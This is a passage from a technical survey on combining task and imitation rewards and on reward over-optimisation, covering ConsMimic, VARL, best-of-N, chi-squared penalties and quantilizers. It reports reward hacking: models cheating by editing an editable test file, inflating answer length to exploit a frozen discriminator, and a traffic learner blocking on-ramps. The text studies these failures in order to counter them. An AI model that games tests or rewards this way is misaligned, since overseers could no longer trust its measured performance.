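The learner tries to raise this objective, while λ moves in the opposite direction:

new λ = λ − step size · ( v_task − q · v_best ), but never below 0

When the robot walks, its task reward is 0.5 below the threshold of 0.9. With a step size of 0.1, each update raises λ by 0.05. Once λ passes 1.1, jogging scores higher than walking. The robot then jogs and exactly meets the threshold, so λ stops changing. A multiplier of 1.1 is equivalent to a task weight of about 52% in the weighted sum, so the procedure finds a weight that the designer would otherwise have to search for.

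In practice λ could grow very large and destabilise training, so Wen and colleagues convert it to a share between 0 and 1:

task share = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−λ) ), and style share = 1 − task share

At λ = 0 the two rewards have equal weight, and at λ = 2 the task reward gets 88% of the weight. The weights apply to standardised estimates of how good each action was under each reward, much as in the tennis experiment. This bounded version is more stable, but it no longer solves the constrained problem exactly.

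The designer also needs a value for v_best, which nobody knows in advance. If it is too high, no policy can meet the constraint, and if it is too low, the learner can meet the constraint with poor performance. ConsMimic therefore begins with a warm-up that trains on the task alone. The average return at the end of the warm-up becomes the first v_best, which rises whenever the learner later does better, so the threshold is always a fraction of a return the learner has achieved. But if the warm-up gets stuck on a mediocre way of doing the task, 90% of v_best may still be far below the best possible return.

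Wen and colleagues compared ConsMimic against fixed style shares of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 on six simulated tasks, deliberately using recordings that didn't match the tasks well. A robot arm had to reach a target efficiently, but its demonstrations followed a wavy path. A four-legged robot had to walk sideways, but its recordings showed mostly forward trotting. A humanoid had to climb stairs and cross stepping stones, but its recordings came from flat ground.

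With a style share of 0.5, the learner imitated the recordings best but failed on the stairs and the stepping stones. With a share of 0, it did the tasks well but moved least like the recordings. ConsMimic did the tasks about as well as the learner with a share of 0, and it imitated the recordings better than the learner did with any fixed share that still let it do the tasks. A share of 0.2 was therefore not a good compromise, although a finer search might have found a better fixed share for each task.

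The fraction q also controlled how closely the robot followed the demonstration. At q = 1 the robot arm ignored the wavy demonstration, at 0.9 it partly followed the path, and at 0.8 it fully followed the path while staying above the threshold. For the main experiments, Wen and colleagues used 0.9 for the arm and the humanoid but 0.7 for the four-legged robot, so a designer may still need to choose q separately for each robot.

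The four-legged robot then trotted back and forth on real ground at 2 metres per second. The ConsMimic policy used 1,143 joules of mechanical energy on average, 14.5% less than the 1,337 joules used by the policy trained on the task alone. But the measurements had spreads of 450 and 515 joules, more than twice the difference, and the robot completed only eight rounds. The evidence for a different gait is stronger. The feet stayed in the air for 0.37 seconds per step instead of 0.28, with spreads of at most 0.04 seconds.

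A constraint on the task doesn't fix problems in the style reward. In the humanoid experiments, the learner sometimes repeated one part of a stride instead of the whole cycle. Wen and colleagues reduced this by also giving the discriminator a mirror image of every movement and averaging the two rewards. This raised a measure of symmetry on the stepping stones from 0.64 to 0.72. ConsMimic also can't separate the useful parts of a demonstration from the harmful ones, so it can only follow the whole demonstration more or less closely.

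### Multiplying the rewards

The third option is to multiply the rewards, so that a learner needs some of both. In their walking tasks, Cheng and colleagues used

reward = r_task · ( floor + (1 − floor) · r_style )

and multiplied the result by a term for smooth movement. The floor is the share of the task reward that the robot keeps even if its style is terrible. Without one, a beginner that moves badly would earn almost nothing for progress on the task.

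Multiplying the rewards doesn't automatically put the task first. With a floor of 0.3, the robot in the example scores 0.33 for walking, 0.40 for jogging and 0.30 for sprinting, so it jogs. With a floor of 0.1, the scores are 0.31, 0.25 and 0.10, so it goes back to walking. The floor is another weight the designer has to set, and Cheng and colleagues used both values in different experiments.

VARL, which Damani and colleagues describe in *Right in the Right Way*, gives the task a stronger position by using a test with only two outcomes:

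reward = pass · D(φ(y))

The reward for a language model's response y is pass(y) · D(φ(y)). Here pass(y) is 1 if the response passes the test and 0 if it fails, φ is the feature map that selects the discriminator's input, and D is the discriminator's probability that the response came from a demonstrator. A wrong answer gets no reward however human it looks, and a correct answer gets more reward the more human it looks. Once the learner's correct answers match the demonstrator's, D is 0.5, so each correct answer still gets a reward of 0.5.

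Using the probability D directly avoids problems that the AIRL and GAIL rewards would cause here. AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), is negative whenever D is below 0.5. A correct answer with D = 0.2 would earn −1.39, less than the zero for a wrong answer, so the learner would be pushed towards wrong answers. GAIL's reward is never negative, but it has no upper limit, so a few answers could dominate an update.

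Since style affects only the reward for correct answers, Damani and colleagues train the discriminator only on correct answers. Otherwise it could tell the learner's answers from the demonstrator's just by detecting mistakes. They also train it for 20 steps before the learner starts, keep a store of past answers as RARO does, and pause its training whenever its accuracy exceeds 80%. These measures reduced the instability of adversarial training but didn't eliminate it.

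### Code, stories and a test that can be cheated

Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks:

| Task | Test | Result with VARL | Training on the test alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | Unit tests | Accuracy rose from 50% to 65% | Similar accuracy, but with large rewrites |
| Writing stories | An AI judge prefers the story to a human one | Win rate rose from 2% to 22% | Slightly higher win rate, but less variety |
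| Number puzzles | A test file that the learner can edit | True accuracy rose from 20% to 60% | Cheating on nearly every puzzle |

In the first task, the demonstrations were 22,000 human fixes to faulty Python programs. People usually change only a few words or symbols. The model trained only on unit tests learned to rewrite programs from scratch, even though it was prompted not to. VARL kept edits about as small as the human ones. SFT and the discriminator used without unit tests also produced small edits, but neither improved accuracy much. A discriminator can easily learn from examples to recognise a small edit, but judging whether the fix works would require understanding the program.

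No program can check whether a story is good, so the task reward was based on whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite preferred the learner's story to a human one from Reddit. A different model, GPT-5.5, judged the final comparisons. More than half of the stories from the model trained only on the Gemini judge's preferences had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories, and around 30% were overwritten. VARL stayed much closer to the human mix of styles, but its win rate was 22%, so GPT-5.5 still usually preferred the human story.

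Damani and colleagues had an AI model summarise each story's plot, style and tone for the discriminator. They did this because a discriminator that read whole stories relied on their length and made the length of the learner's stories fluctuate widely. For code, they only removed the model's reasoning, because the human fixes didn't include any.

The number puzzles tested what happens when the task reward is flawed. In this version of Countdown, the game used to test RARO, the model also had to return a solution file and an unchanged test file. The training reward was calculated by running the solution against the returned test file, so the model could get full reward by rewriting the test. A separate evaluation used the original test to measure true accuracy. One in ten demonstrations also included cheating.

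Models trained on the flawed test alone, starting from SFT, cheated more than 96% of the time. A KL penalty hardly helped at any strength Damani and colleagues tried (β = 0, 0.001 or 0.01). They suggest this is because the penalty adds up differences token by token, and a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one. VARL's discriminator scores the whole answer, and with it the model cheated only 1% of the time.

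During training with VARL, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell again. If 90% of the learner's passing answers cheat but only 10% of the demonstrations do, an ideal discriminator would score a cheating answer 0.1 and an honest one 0.9. An honest answer would then earn nine times as much reward. This difference shrinks as the learner cheats less, and disappears when the learner cheats as often as the demonstrator, so exact imitation would leave about 10% of passing answers cheating. The measured rate was lower, but the calculation shows that this protection against cheating depends on the demonstrator being mostly honest. The discriminator also needs input that reveals the cheating, and here the feature map included the edited test file.

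Damani and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them. The choice made little difference on bug fixing, but multiplying worked much better on the puzzles. This is because when an answer exploits the flawed test and the discriminator gives it a low score, the sum still includes the full point from the test, while the product is close to zero.

### Which objective comes first

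VARL can lead a learner to give up accuracy for style, even though an incorrect answer earns no reward and Damani and colleagues describe style as secondary to correctness. They show that the average reward on a prompt is the pass rate multiplied by the average style score of the correct answers, so a higher style score can outweigh a lower pass rate. Suppose rewriting a program passes the tests 80% of the time and has a style score of 0.2, while a small edit passes 60% of the time and scores 0.5. The average rewards are 0.16 and 0.30, so the learner makes small edits and its accuracy falls by 20 points. VARL didn't lose accuracy like this on bug fixing.

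| Method | What the designer chooses | Which objective has priority | What the method guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Two weights | Neither, since a gain in one can make up for a loss in the other | No minimum level of task performance |
| Constraint | A fraction of the best task return | The task up to the threshold, then style | Roughly that fraction of the best return achieved, if the multiplier settles |
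| Product with a pass/fail test | The test and the feature map | Passing the test, for each answer | No reward for an answer that fails, but no minimum pass rate |

The constraint is the most suitable of the three methods when poor task performance would be dangerous or expensive, because only the constraint lets the designer set a minimum for it. It works less well if the task reward is flawed. On the number puzzles, ConsMimic would require the model to keep 90% of its best score even if it had earned that score by cheating. If the rewards are multiplied instead, a low style score can cancel a task reward that the model should not have received.

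In all three methods, the designer chooses how heavily to weight style against the task. In route choice, by contrast, drivers reveal how they weigh travel time against tolls. A recording of someone walking on flat ground doesn't show how much they would change their gait to climb stairs. To learn that from demonstrations, the designer would also need recordings of people on stairs.

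## When the learned reward is pushed too far

Learned rewards contain errors, so each is only a proxy for what the designer wants, and making it as strong as possible can be unsafe. The gold reward is a separate standard that represents what the designer wants, such as a person's judgement or the score of a much larger reward model. Over-optimisation means pushing the proxy reward so far that the gold reward levels off or falls.

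### Selecting for errors

A response can get a high proxy reward because it is good or because its proxy reward is too high for its quality, and a learner that seeks high scores finds both kinds. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bid tends to overestimate the item's value. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of the gold reward and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any advantage in proxy reward is then error, so a response that scores 2.5 points above average has an expected gold reward only 1.25 points above average.

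In that case the gold reward keeps rising, but more slowly. It falls if the highest proxy rewards belong mainly to bad responses. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward for 999 responses in 1,000, and these rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The remaining response exploits a flaw in the proxy and has a proxy reward of 10 but a gold reward of −5. The table shows the results of best-of-N, which keeps the response with the highest proxy reward out of N.

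| N | Chance of sampling an exploit | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.90 | 1.66 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.82 | 1.89 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 4.45 | 1.06 |
| 1,024 | 64.1% | 7.58 | −2.04 |

The reward has the same flaw in every row, but the flaw hardly affects the outcomes at N = 16 and determines most of them at N = 1,024.

### Answers longer than the experts'

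*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* describes a clear case of a reward learned from demonstrations being pushed too far. PARED's discriminator takes eight features of each response as input, including its length. In one experiment, the researchers fitted the discriminator once, froze it, and used it to train a Qwen model that had already been through SFT. The model's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532.

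The fitted weights explain why. With length measured in units of 2,048 tokens, the weight on length was 2.57 for adult readers and 3.75 for children, and the weight on its square was 2.75 and 0.88. Ignoring interactions with the other features, an increase from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the discriminator's odds that an expert wrote the answer by about 11 for adults and 8 for children. Because the weights on length and its square are both positive, the reward keeps rising as answers get longer.

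The researchers also measured how often the discriminator ranked a new demonstration above one of the learner's answers. A discriminator that couldn't distinguish the two would do so 50% of the time. With the frozen discriminator, the rate fell to 7.6%, so it scored the learner's answers as more expert-like than the experts' own about 92% of the time. In a matching run that refitted the discriminator as the learner changed, the rate stayed near 54% and answers stayed near 648 tokens.

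The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each trained model's answers to those of the original model.

| Features | Starting point | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | After SFT | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| All eight | Original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Seven, without length | After SFT | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Seven, without length | Original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |

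SFT alone had reached 79.0%, so training on the frozen reward undid most of SFT's benefit, despite a KL penalty. Removing length from the feature map worked almost as well as refitting after SFT, and better when training started from the original model. But a designer who removes a feature has to know in advance that the learner will exploit it.

A model can exploit length just as easily when the reward is written by hand. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. Its responses grew until they filled the 256-token limit, which cut off the final line, where the answer belonged. The share of responses with a readable answer fell from 90% to 10.9%, and accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. The model was right on 66% of the roughly 35 questions it still answered, so it may not have lost much ability,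 but that is a small sample. Sahoo and Shenk couldn't tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer.

### How much optimisation the data can support

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured over-optimisation for rewards learned from pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator picks the better of two responses. They used a fixed gold reward model as the annotator. As the learner's KL divergence from the reference policy grew, the gold reward first rose in proportion to the square root of the divergence, then declined. They also varied the amount of data but found no equally clean law for its effect.

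Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. After training on M comparisons, a learner whose divergence is at most K can improve on the reference by no more than

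gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

One half of the proof concerns the divergence budget K. By the derivation of the exponential rule, expected reward minus β times the divergence is at most β·log Z. If gold rewards are normally distributed under the reference policy, β·log Z is the average reward plus σ²/(2β), so

gain ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

This is true for every positive β. The right side is smallest at β = σ/√(2K), where it equals σ√(2K).

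The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and provide no information about any others, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the compared responses suit a given prompt, and the learner can't do better than pick the best of them. The best of m normally distributed values is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. With m = 2pM, this gives the second limit, apart from the 1 inside the logarithm.

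Aouad and colleagues also show that a learner can get close to the limit. With M comparisons, an annotator can compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which ranks them completely. The learner can then choose the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. Since log √M is half of log M, this method comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit when the budget and the dataset are large.

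The divergence budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one lets the learner exploit errors more. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, which justifies only about twice the budget and raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data M, they found the N at which best-of-N reached the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. This is strong evidence for slow, logarithmic growth but weaker evidence for the square root. When the smallest proxy had noisy labels, log M fitted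 slightly better than √(log M). They reweighted or selected responses from a fixed model and didn't train any policies on the rewards.

The theorem also doesn't explain why the gold reward declines. Its proof uses a proxy that is the best possible estimate given the data, and optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the gold reward on average. Real reward models are less accurate than this proxy.

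Applying this law to demonstrations is an inference. The limit of σ√(2K) doesn't depend on the kind of data, so it applies if gold rewards are roughly normal under the reference policy. But the limit based on M assumes that the responses in the dataset were chosen without regard to their quality. A demonstrator tries to provide good responses, so M demonstrations may support more improvement than M comparisons. It seems reasonable to expect a reward fitted to a few hundred demonstrations to support less optimisation than one fitted to many thousands, but nobody has established how quickly the supportable amount grows with the number of demonstrations.

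### Why low average error isn't enough

Developers usually check a learned reward on new data from the same source as its training data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Lukas Fluri and colleagues argued that low error on such data doesn't guarantee low regret, which is the return lost compared with the best policy. Optimisation changes which situations the policy encounters, and therefore which errors in the reward affect the return.

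In the best-of-N example, the reward is wrong by 15 points on one response in 1,000, so its average error on the reference policy's responses is only 0.015. For a learner that always exploits the flaw, the average error is 15. In general,

learner's average error ≤ (largest value of π(y)/π_ref(y)) · reference's average error

where the errors are absolute values. The largest ratio here is 1,000. A test on the reference's responses measures the second factor, but training can make the first one enormous. The robot that moved a spoon behind a patient's head had learned from a reward that was right about 97.6% of new pairs.

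Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found the same pattern in five settings. In each, the proxy and gold rewards were correlated under the reference policy, but the correlation broke down after training. In one setting, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic, and the gold reward is a short total commute. Average speed is a good proxy when people drive normally. But a learner trained to maximise it blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic already on the motorway moved quickly while the cars on the ramps never got through.

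### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the learner where the reward is accurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that its success depends on how rare the reward's largest errors are. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger, a learner can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence and almost no improvement in gold reward.

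Suppose the chance that the reference's response has an error above t is 1/t³. One response in 10¹⁸ then has an error of more than a million. A learner that produces such responses once in 100,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the reference, raises its average proxy reward by at least 10. Its divergence is about

0.00001 · log( 0.00001 / 10⁻¹⁸ ) ≈ 0.0003

so at β = 1 the penalty is only 0.0003, compared with a gain of 10. A learner that aims for even larger errors, even less often, gets the same gain for a smaller penalty. Its gold reward barely changes because it almost always acts like the reference.

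This doesn't work with light tails. If the chance of an error above t is exp(−t), the same gain of 10 requires a divergence of nearly 10 however large t is. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error and the gold reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the gold reward has no upper limit, then lowering β towards zero raises the gold reward without limit. But they think the independence assumption probably fails in practice. For example, making an answer longer might raise its proxy reward but lower its gold reward.

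They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models. The scores were mostly close to a normal distribution, and a search for token sequences with extreme scores found none that would raise the average reward enough to justify the divergence. Using the best sequence in 1 of every 100 responses would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of about 13. These reward models seem to be light-tailed, although future ones may not be. Even if a reward model has heavy tails, only some of the high-scoring policies are bad, and training may not find them.

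A bounded reward prevents only this kind of over-optimisation. PARED's reward can't exceed zero, and the learner still exploited it.

### Penalising rare behaviour more heavily

Even a huge ratio between the learner's and the reference's probabilities adds little to the KL divergence if the behaviour remains rare, because only the ratio's logarithm counts. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

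χ² = Σ π(a) · ( π(a) / π_ref(a) ) − 1

If the reference takes the motorway 80% of the time and the back road 20%, a learner that takes the motorway 10% of the time and the back road 90% has a KL divergence from it of 1.15 and a χ² divergence of 3.06. In the heavy-tailed example, where the KL divergence was 0.0003, the χ² divergence is about 100 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues base a guarantee on this divergence. Let c be the correlation between the proxy and gold rewards under the reference policy, and measure each reward in standard deviations. The proxy is then c times the gold reward plus a remainder, which has variance 1 − c² and is uncorrelated with the gold reward. Moving from the reference to the learner can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − c²) · χ²). Any gain in proxy reward beyond that must come from the gold reward, so

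gold gain ≥ (1/c) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − c²) · χ² ) )

With χ² = 1, the proxy must rise by more than 0.44 standard deviations to guarantee an improvement if c = 0.9, and by more than 0.87 if c = 0.5. Training maximises the expression in large brackets, so a less accurate proxy needs a stronger penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this approach.

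In tasks with many steps, the ratio has to compare how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there. Comparing only their action probabilities can miss small differences that add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a learner gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, and the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Since nobody can calculate how often a complex policy reaches each state, Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the ratio with a discriminator, as GAIL does.

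| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, thousands | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose, thousands | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The table gives the median gold reward over five training runs. For a chatbot whose whole response counts as one action, penalties on actions and on states are equivalent, and the difference between the two divergences is too small to be reliable. The advantage is clearest for glucose, where the KL penalty didn't improve on the reference. However, each figure is for the best penalty strength, which a designer couldn't have picked this way without the gold reward. Estimating c also requires some gold rewards, and the guarantee doesn't cover a learner that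 does things the reference never does.

### Correcting the reward during training

A designer can keep correcting the reward instead of limiting the learner. This usually takes a lot of human effort when the reward is learned from comparisons, because people have to judge the learner's new responses. It takes less effort with demonstrations, because the only new data the discriminator needs are the learner's latest responses.

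Refitting works only if the feature map reveals the exploit, as PARED's did because length was one of its features. It also brings the instability of adversarial training, although PARED's runs showed none. As with GAIL, the final reward may be of little use for training another learner.

Ackermann and colleagues keep the reward fixed and apply the idea behind their work on reference resets, that the reward is more reliable in flat regions than on sharp peaks. They favour flat regions directly, with a penalty proportional to the squared size of the gradient of the expected reward. In their experiments with language models, this did better than a KL penalty and prevented one model from exploiting an AI judge of mathematics answers. Estimating the gradient penalty takes an extra gradient calculation per update. Their theory doesn't cover regions where the reward is flat but wrong, and the method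 may not help with a reward like PARED's, which rose steadily with length.

### Stopping at the right strength

Khalaf and colleagues showed that as N grows in best-of-N, the average gold reward always rises, always falls, or changes direction exactly once, which makes the right strength easier to find. In the example at the start, the average gold reward peaks near N = 55.

Their method, HedgeTune, finds the turning point in three steps:

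1. Score a set of the reference's responses with both the proxy and the gold reward.
2. Convert each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1, and work out g(u), the average gold reward at that percentile.
3. Find the N at which the average of g(u) · N · u^(N−1) over all u stops changing.

The factor N · u^(N−1) is the probability density of the highest of N percentiles, so the same set of scores can be used for every N. The turning point can be a minimum instead of a maximum, if a little optimisation hurts and more helps, so a developer should check which it is.

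HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which samples one of N responses with probability proportional to exp(λ · reward) instead of taking the top one. In a test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the proxy's ranking of the top 5%. Once N reached about 50, the best λ gave an average gold reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N. In tests with trained reward models, tuning found the peak in gold reward when there was one. When the proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, the best setting was not to use the proxy.

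Tuning N requires a single round of gold scores, from people or from a model too expensive to run on every response. The chosen N is reliable only if later prompts resemble the ones used for tuning.

### Aiming for the demonstrators' score

A designer who has demonstrations can also ask the learner to match their score instead of maximising it. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, replace the reward for a response y with

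−( r(x, y) − r(x, y_demo) )²

where y_demo is the demonstration for the same prompt x. A response that scores higher than the demonstration is then penalised as much as one that scores lower by the same amount. This resembles feature matching, with the learned reward as the only feature.

In one experiment, the reward was the probability that a frozen language model gave to the text. A learner that maximised this reward produced repetitive text, to which the frozen model gave a far higher probability than it gave to real Wikipedia articles. With the new objective, the learner's average reward was within 1% of the articles' and its text read more naturally. When the task was to write positive film reviews, maximising the reward without a KL penalty produced very unnatural text. The new objective avoided this without having to search for a suitable β.

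Matching the demonstrations' average reward doesn't constrain anything the reward leaves out. In a summarisation task, the learner's average reward was 4.17, almost the same as the demonstrations' 4.14, but its summaries averaged 138 tokens and the demonstrations only 40. Rita and colleagues then added length as a second reward with its own target, and the average length fell to 39 tokens. A weighted sum of the two rewards gave an average of 50 tokens, fairly close to the demonstrations, but required a search for the right weight.

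The method needs a demonstration for every training prompt, and it carries over any bias in how the reward scores those demonstrations. It also removes the chance for the learner to surpass the demonstrators on the learned reward. With the frozen PARED discriminator, a target like this would have removed the incentive to outscore the experts, but the learner could still have made up for a less helpful answer with extra length.

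### Choosing at random from the best

Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit, the quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI, the alignment research institute where Taylor worked, summarized the main result in *New paper* (2015). The expected harm is at most 10 times the reference policy's if q is 0.1, and at most 100 times if q is 0.01.

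The proof takes one line. A quantilizer never chooses an action more than 1/q times as often as the reference does, so if costs are never negative,

quantilizer's expected cost ≤ (1/q) · reference's expected cost

This is the same inequality as for average errors, except that the designer now sets the largest ratio directly. In the earlier example, the proxy overrates an exploit by 15 points, so the expected error from exploits is 0.015 under the reference. With q = 0.1, that error is at most 0.15 and the average gold reward is about 1.69, however bad the proxy's ranking is within the top tenth.

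Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, since it chooses any response at most N times as often as the reference does. But a quantilizer gets the highest possible proxy reward for the same limit. If rewards are normally distributed, choosing from the top tenth gains about 1.75 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.54 for best-of-10.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, applied quantilization to demonstrations by cloning only the highest-scoring ones. The guarantee then holds only if the proxy never underrates behaviour by more than a fixed amount. If the proxy can underrate behaviour without limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

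Carey tested the method with deliberately flawed rewards, such as one that encouraged a hopping robot to lean forward. Quantilizers got a higher gold reward than reinforcement learning on all three tasks. However, they clearly beat cloning all the demonstrations only on the hopping robot, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than cloning on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, which was the only task where the guarantee applied. A small q also leaves fewer demonstrations to learn from, and 1% of Carey's 3,835 hopping demonstrations is only 38.

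The guarantee also weakens quickly if a quantilizer makes a separate choice at every step. After 20 choices from the top tenth, a sequence of actions can be 10²⁰ times as likely as under the reference. To keep that factor to at most 10, the quantilizer has to choose among whole sequences, which requires sampling many sequences for each one it uses.

### Which remedy fits a reward learned from demonstrations

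| Remedy | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting | The feature map reveals the exploit | Repeated fitting, and possible instability |
| Tuning best-of-N | Later prompts resemble those used for tuning | Gold scores for one set of responses |
| χ² penalty | The correlation with the gold reward is known, and the learner stays within what the reference does | Some gold rewards, and a discriminator for long tasks |
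| Matching the demonstrators' score | The reward scores the demonstrations sensibly | A demonstration for every prompt, and no improvement beyond their score |
| Quantilizer | The reference's expected cost is low, and the proxy's underestimates are limited | Many samples per response, or fewer demonstrations to clone |

Refitting is the natural choice if the designer can keep training the discriminator, since it needs neither gold rewards nor new demonstrations. If the reward has to stay fixed, the choice depends mainly on whether the designer has any gold rewards, which can be used to tune the strength directly. Without them, the designer can still choose q or match the demonstrators' score.

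A designer without gold rewards can also use new demonstrations to detect over-optimisation. In the frozen PARED run, the discriminator rated the learner's answers above the experts' about 92% of the time, which a designer could have measured during training without judging any answers. Stopping once the figure passes 50% would be an easy precaution, but it wouldn't catch an exploit that keeps the learner's scores at or below the experts'.
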